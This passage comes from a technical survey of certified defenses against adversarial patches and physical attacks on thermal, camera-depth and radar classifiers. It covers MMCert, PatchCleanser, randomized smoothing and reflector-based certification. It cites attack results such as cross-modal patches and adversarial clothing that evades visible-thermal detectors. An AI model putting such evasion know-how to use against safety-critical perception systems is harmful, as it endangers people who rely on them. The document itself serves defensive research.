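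The defense also takes a lot of computing time. Certifying all 666 mask pairs with 99.9% confidence overall requires about 13,400 unanimous samples per pair, or almost 9 million classifications for one chip. Running the defense on incoming chips would take fewer classifications, but every masked image would still need many noisy copies. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, describes the computing time of certified defenses as already hard to reconcile with real-time driving.

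The combined guarantee is of little use for thermal equalization. Even under pure histogram equalization, a 2% patch can shift each of the other pixels by about 5 gray levels, which gives a norm of about 11 over a 640 by 512 frame. Masking the raw frame before equalization removes the problem without adding noise.

### Sampling two sensors separately

A guarantee can also cover changes anywhere in an image, as long as it limits how many pixels change. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* includes preliminary results for such scattered changes in a single image. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to models that combine several sensors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists it as the first certified defense for such models.

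Under MMCert's threat model, the attacker can change up to r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second to any values at the same time. An element may be a pixel, a video frame or an audio frame. The defense draws k₁ elements at random from the first input and k₂ from the second, and runs the model on only those elements. It repeats this 100 times and takes a vote over the predictions.

Let q be the probability that a sample contains no altered element. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the output is safe if the top label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least

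2(1 − q).

This is the ablation rule in terms of probabilities, with 1 − q as the share of votes that an attacker can change.

Wang and colleagues ran tests on two datasets. KITTI Road pairs color images with depth images, both 375 by 1,242 pixels, and the model marks the drivable road. Only 289 of its scenes have public labels, and 58 of those served as the test set. RAVDESS contains recordings of actors speaking with different emotions, each with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Neither dataset includes thermal or radar images.

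On RAVDESS, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of test recordings when the attacker could change eight frames of each kind. The earlier method, which samples from both inputs as one pool, guaranteed none. At ten frames of each kind, MMCert's certified accuracy was also zero because there were too few votes. A guarantee at that level requires a lead of about 93 percentage points, but 100 unanimous votes establish a top-label probability of only about 91.5% at the confidence level used.

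The theorem implies that the guarantee covers only small attacks on KITTI Road, where each sample keeps 9,000 color pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Even if every vote agreed, the proof could cover at most 31 altered pixels in each image, fewer than in a 6-by-6 square. If the attacker could change only the depth image, the limit would be about 320 pixels, because each sample includes so few depth pixels. The defender can therefore protect the more exposed sensor by sampling fewer of its pixels.

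A patch that attacks both sensors removes this option. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimized the shape of a single patch to fool a visible-light and an infrared detector together, with success rates of 73.33% and 69.17%. MMCert's proof still covers such an attack if the patch is small enough, but with both sensors attacked, the samples may contain little of the scene.

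Suppose the 640-pixel person from the earlier example wears a patch that covers 14 by 14 pixels in each of two 640-by-512 images. Then q exceeds one half only if a sample contains at most about 1,160 pixels from the two images combined. On average, about two of these pixels would show the person.

MMCert has this drawback because it does not use the shape and position of the patch. A real patch is compact and usually appears in the same place in both images. If the images are aligned, the defender can treat them as one image with four channels and hide the same rectangle in all of them. PatchCleanser's proof then applies unchanged, and a patch that affects both sensors needs no larger masks than a patch that affects one. This is again a derivation, and it needs a margin for misalignment between the two cameras. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping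 RGB-T Pattern* (2026) presents clothing whose visible and thermal patterns lie in different places, so P must enclose both.

Without a guarantee, a second sensor offers less protection than it seems to. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that segments street scenes using color and thermal images. Small changes to every pixel of the thermal image alone reduced the network's segmentation score to 54.6% of its clean value. Attacking only the color image reduced it to 41.9%, and attacking both reduced it to 33.7%.

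### Certifying reflectors instead of pixels

All the proofs so far cover even pixel patterns that no physical object could produce. A defender could instead certify a classifier against every reflector within stated limits. The model that Ye and colleagues use for OTSA describes a scatterer with seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. Describing three scatterers takes 21 numbers, compared with 7,744 pixel values for an 88-by-88-pixel chip. Peng and colleagues found that the frequency and viewing-angle numbers hardly affect the image, so even fewer numbers matter.

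Researchers have certified robustness to other physical changes in this way. *TSS* (2020), for example, protects against blur by classifying many randomly blurred copies of an image, and its certificate covers a range of blur instead of a norm. *COMMIT* (2024) similarly certifies models that combine a camera with a laser scanner against changes such as rotation.

The method is simplest when two changes in a row amount to one larger change of the same type, as with blur. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that rotation doesn't quite meet this condition. A rotated image has to be interpolated and rounded, so two small rotations don't exactly equal one large one, and the proof must bound the difference. *GSmooth* (2022) handles more complicated changes by training a network to imitate them, but its bound applies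 to the network's imitation rather than the actual change.

Reflectors combine even less well. Adding a random reflector to an attacked chip gives a chip with two reflectors rather than moving the first one slightly, because reflectors add up to a single one only when they are at the same point. A defender could add a reflector of random strength and phase at every point, but that amounts to adding noise to the whole chip, and the radius is as inadequate as before.

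A more direct approach is to simulate a grid of reflectors and use a smoothed classifier to certify the gaps between grid points. By the formulas for MSTAR's Taylor window, moving a reflector with a peak of 1 by one pixel changes the chip by about 1.3 in norm. With a certified radius of 0.5, the grid would need steps of about 0.2 pixels in position and 0.14 in both strength and phase (in radians). For one point-like reflector on a 35-by-18-pixel tank, the grid would contain about 7 million simulated chips, each with thousands of noisy copies. Two reflectors would need more than 10 trillion chips.

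Bounding a whole range of reflectors at once would avoid the grid. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) takes this approach in computer graphics, calculating lower and upper limits for every pixel over a continuous range of scenes and camera positions. In radar, a reflector of amplitude |b| and unknown phase can change a pixel's amplitude from |a| to anything between ||a| − |b|| and |a| + |b|. These limits are valid, but they treat each pixel as independent, so they also allow many images that no reflector could cause. The limits in *Abstract Rendering* are similarly loose when it is uncertain which object is in front.

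Whichever method the defender chooses, a proof about physical reflectors would have to bound four things:

- the number of reflectors and the range of each one's position, strength, length and orientation
- the phase of each echo
- the error between the simulated settings, or the slack in the pixel limits
- the difference between the simulated chip and the one that the radar would record.

The last of these is the hardest to obtain. The scattering model leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle. It is also two-dimensional, so Ye and colleagues plan to move to a three-dimensional one. The proof could tolerate a model error of norm r if the smoothed classifier's radius exceeded the required radius by more than r. Measuring that error would require flying a radar over a real vehicle and real reflectors.
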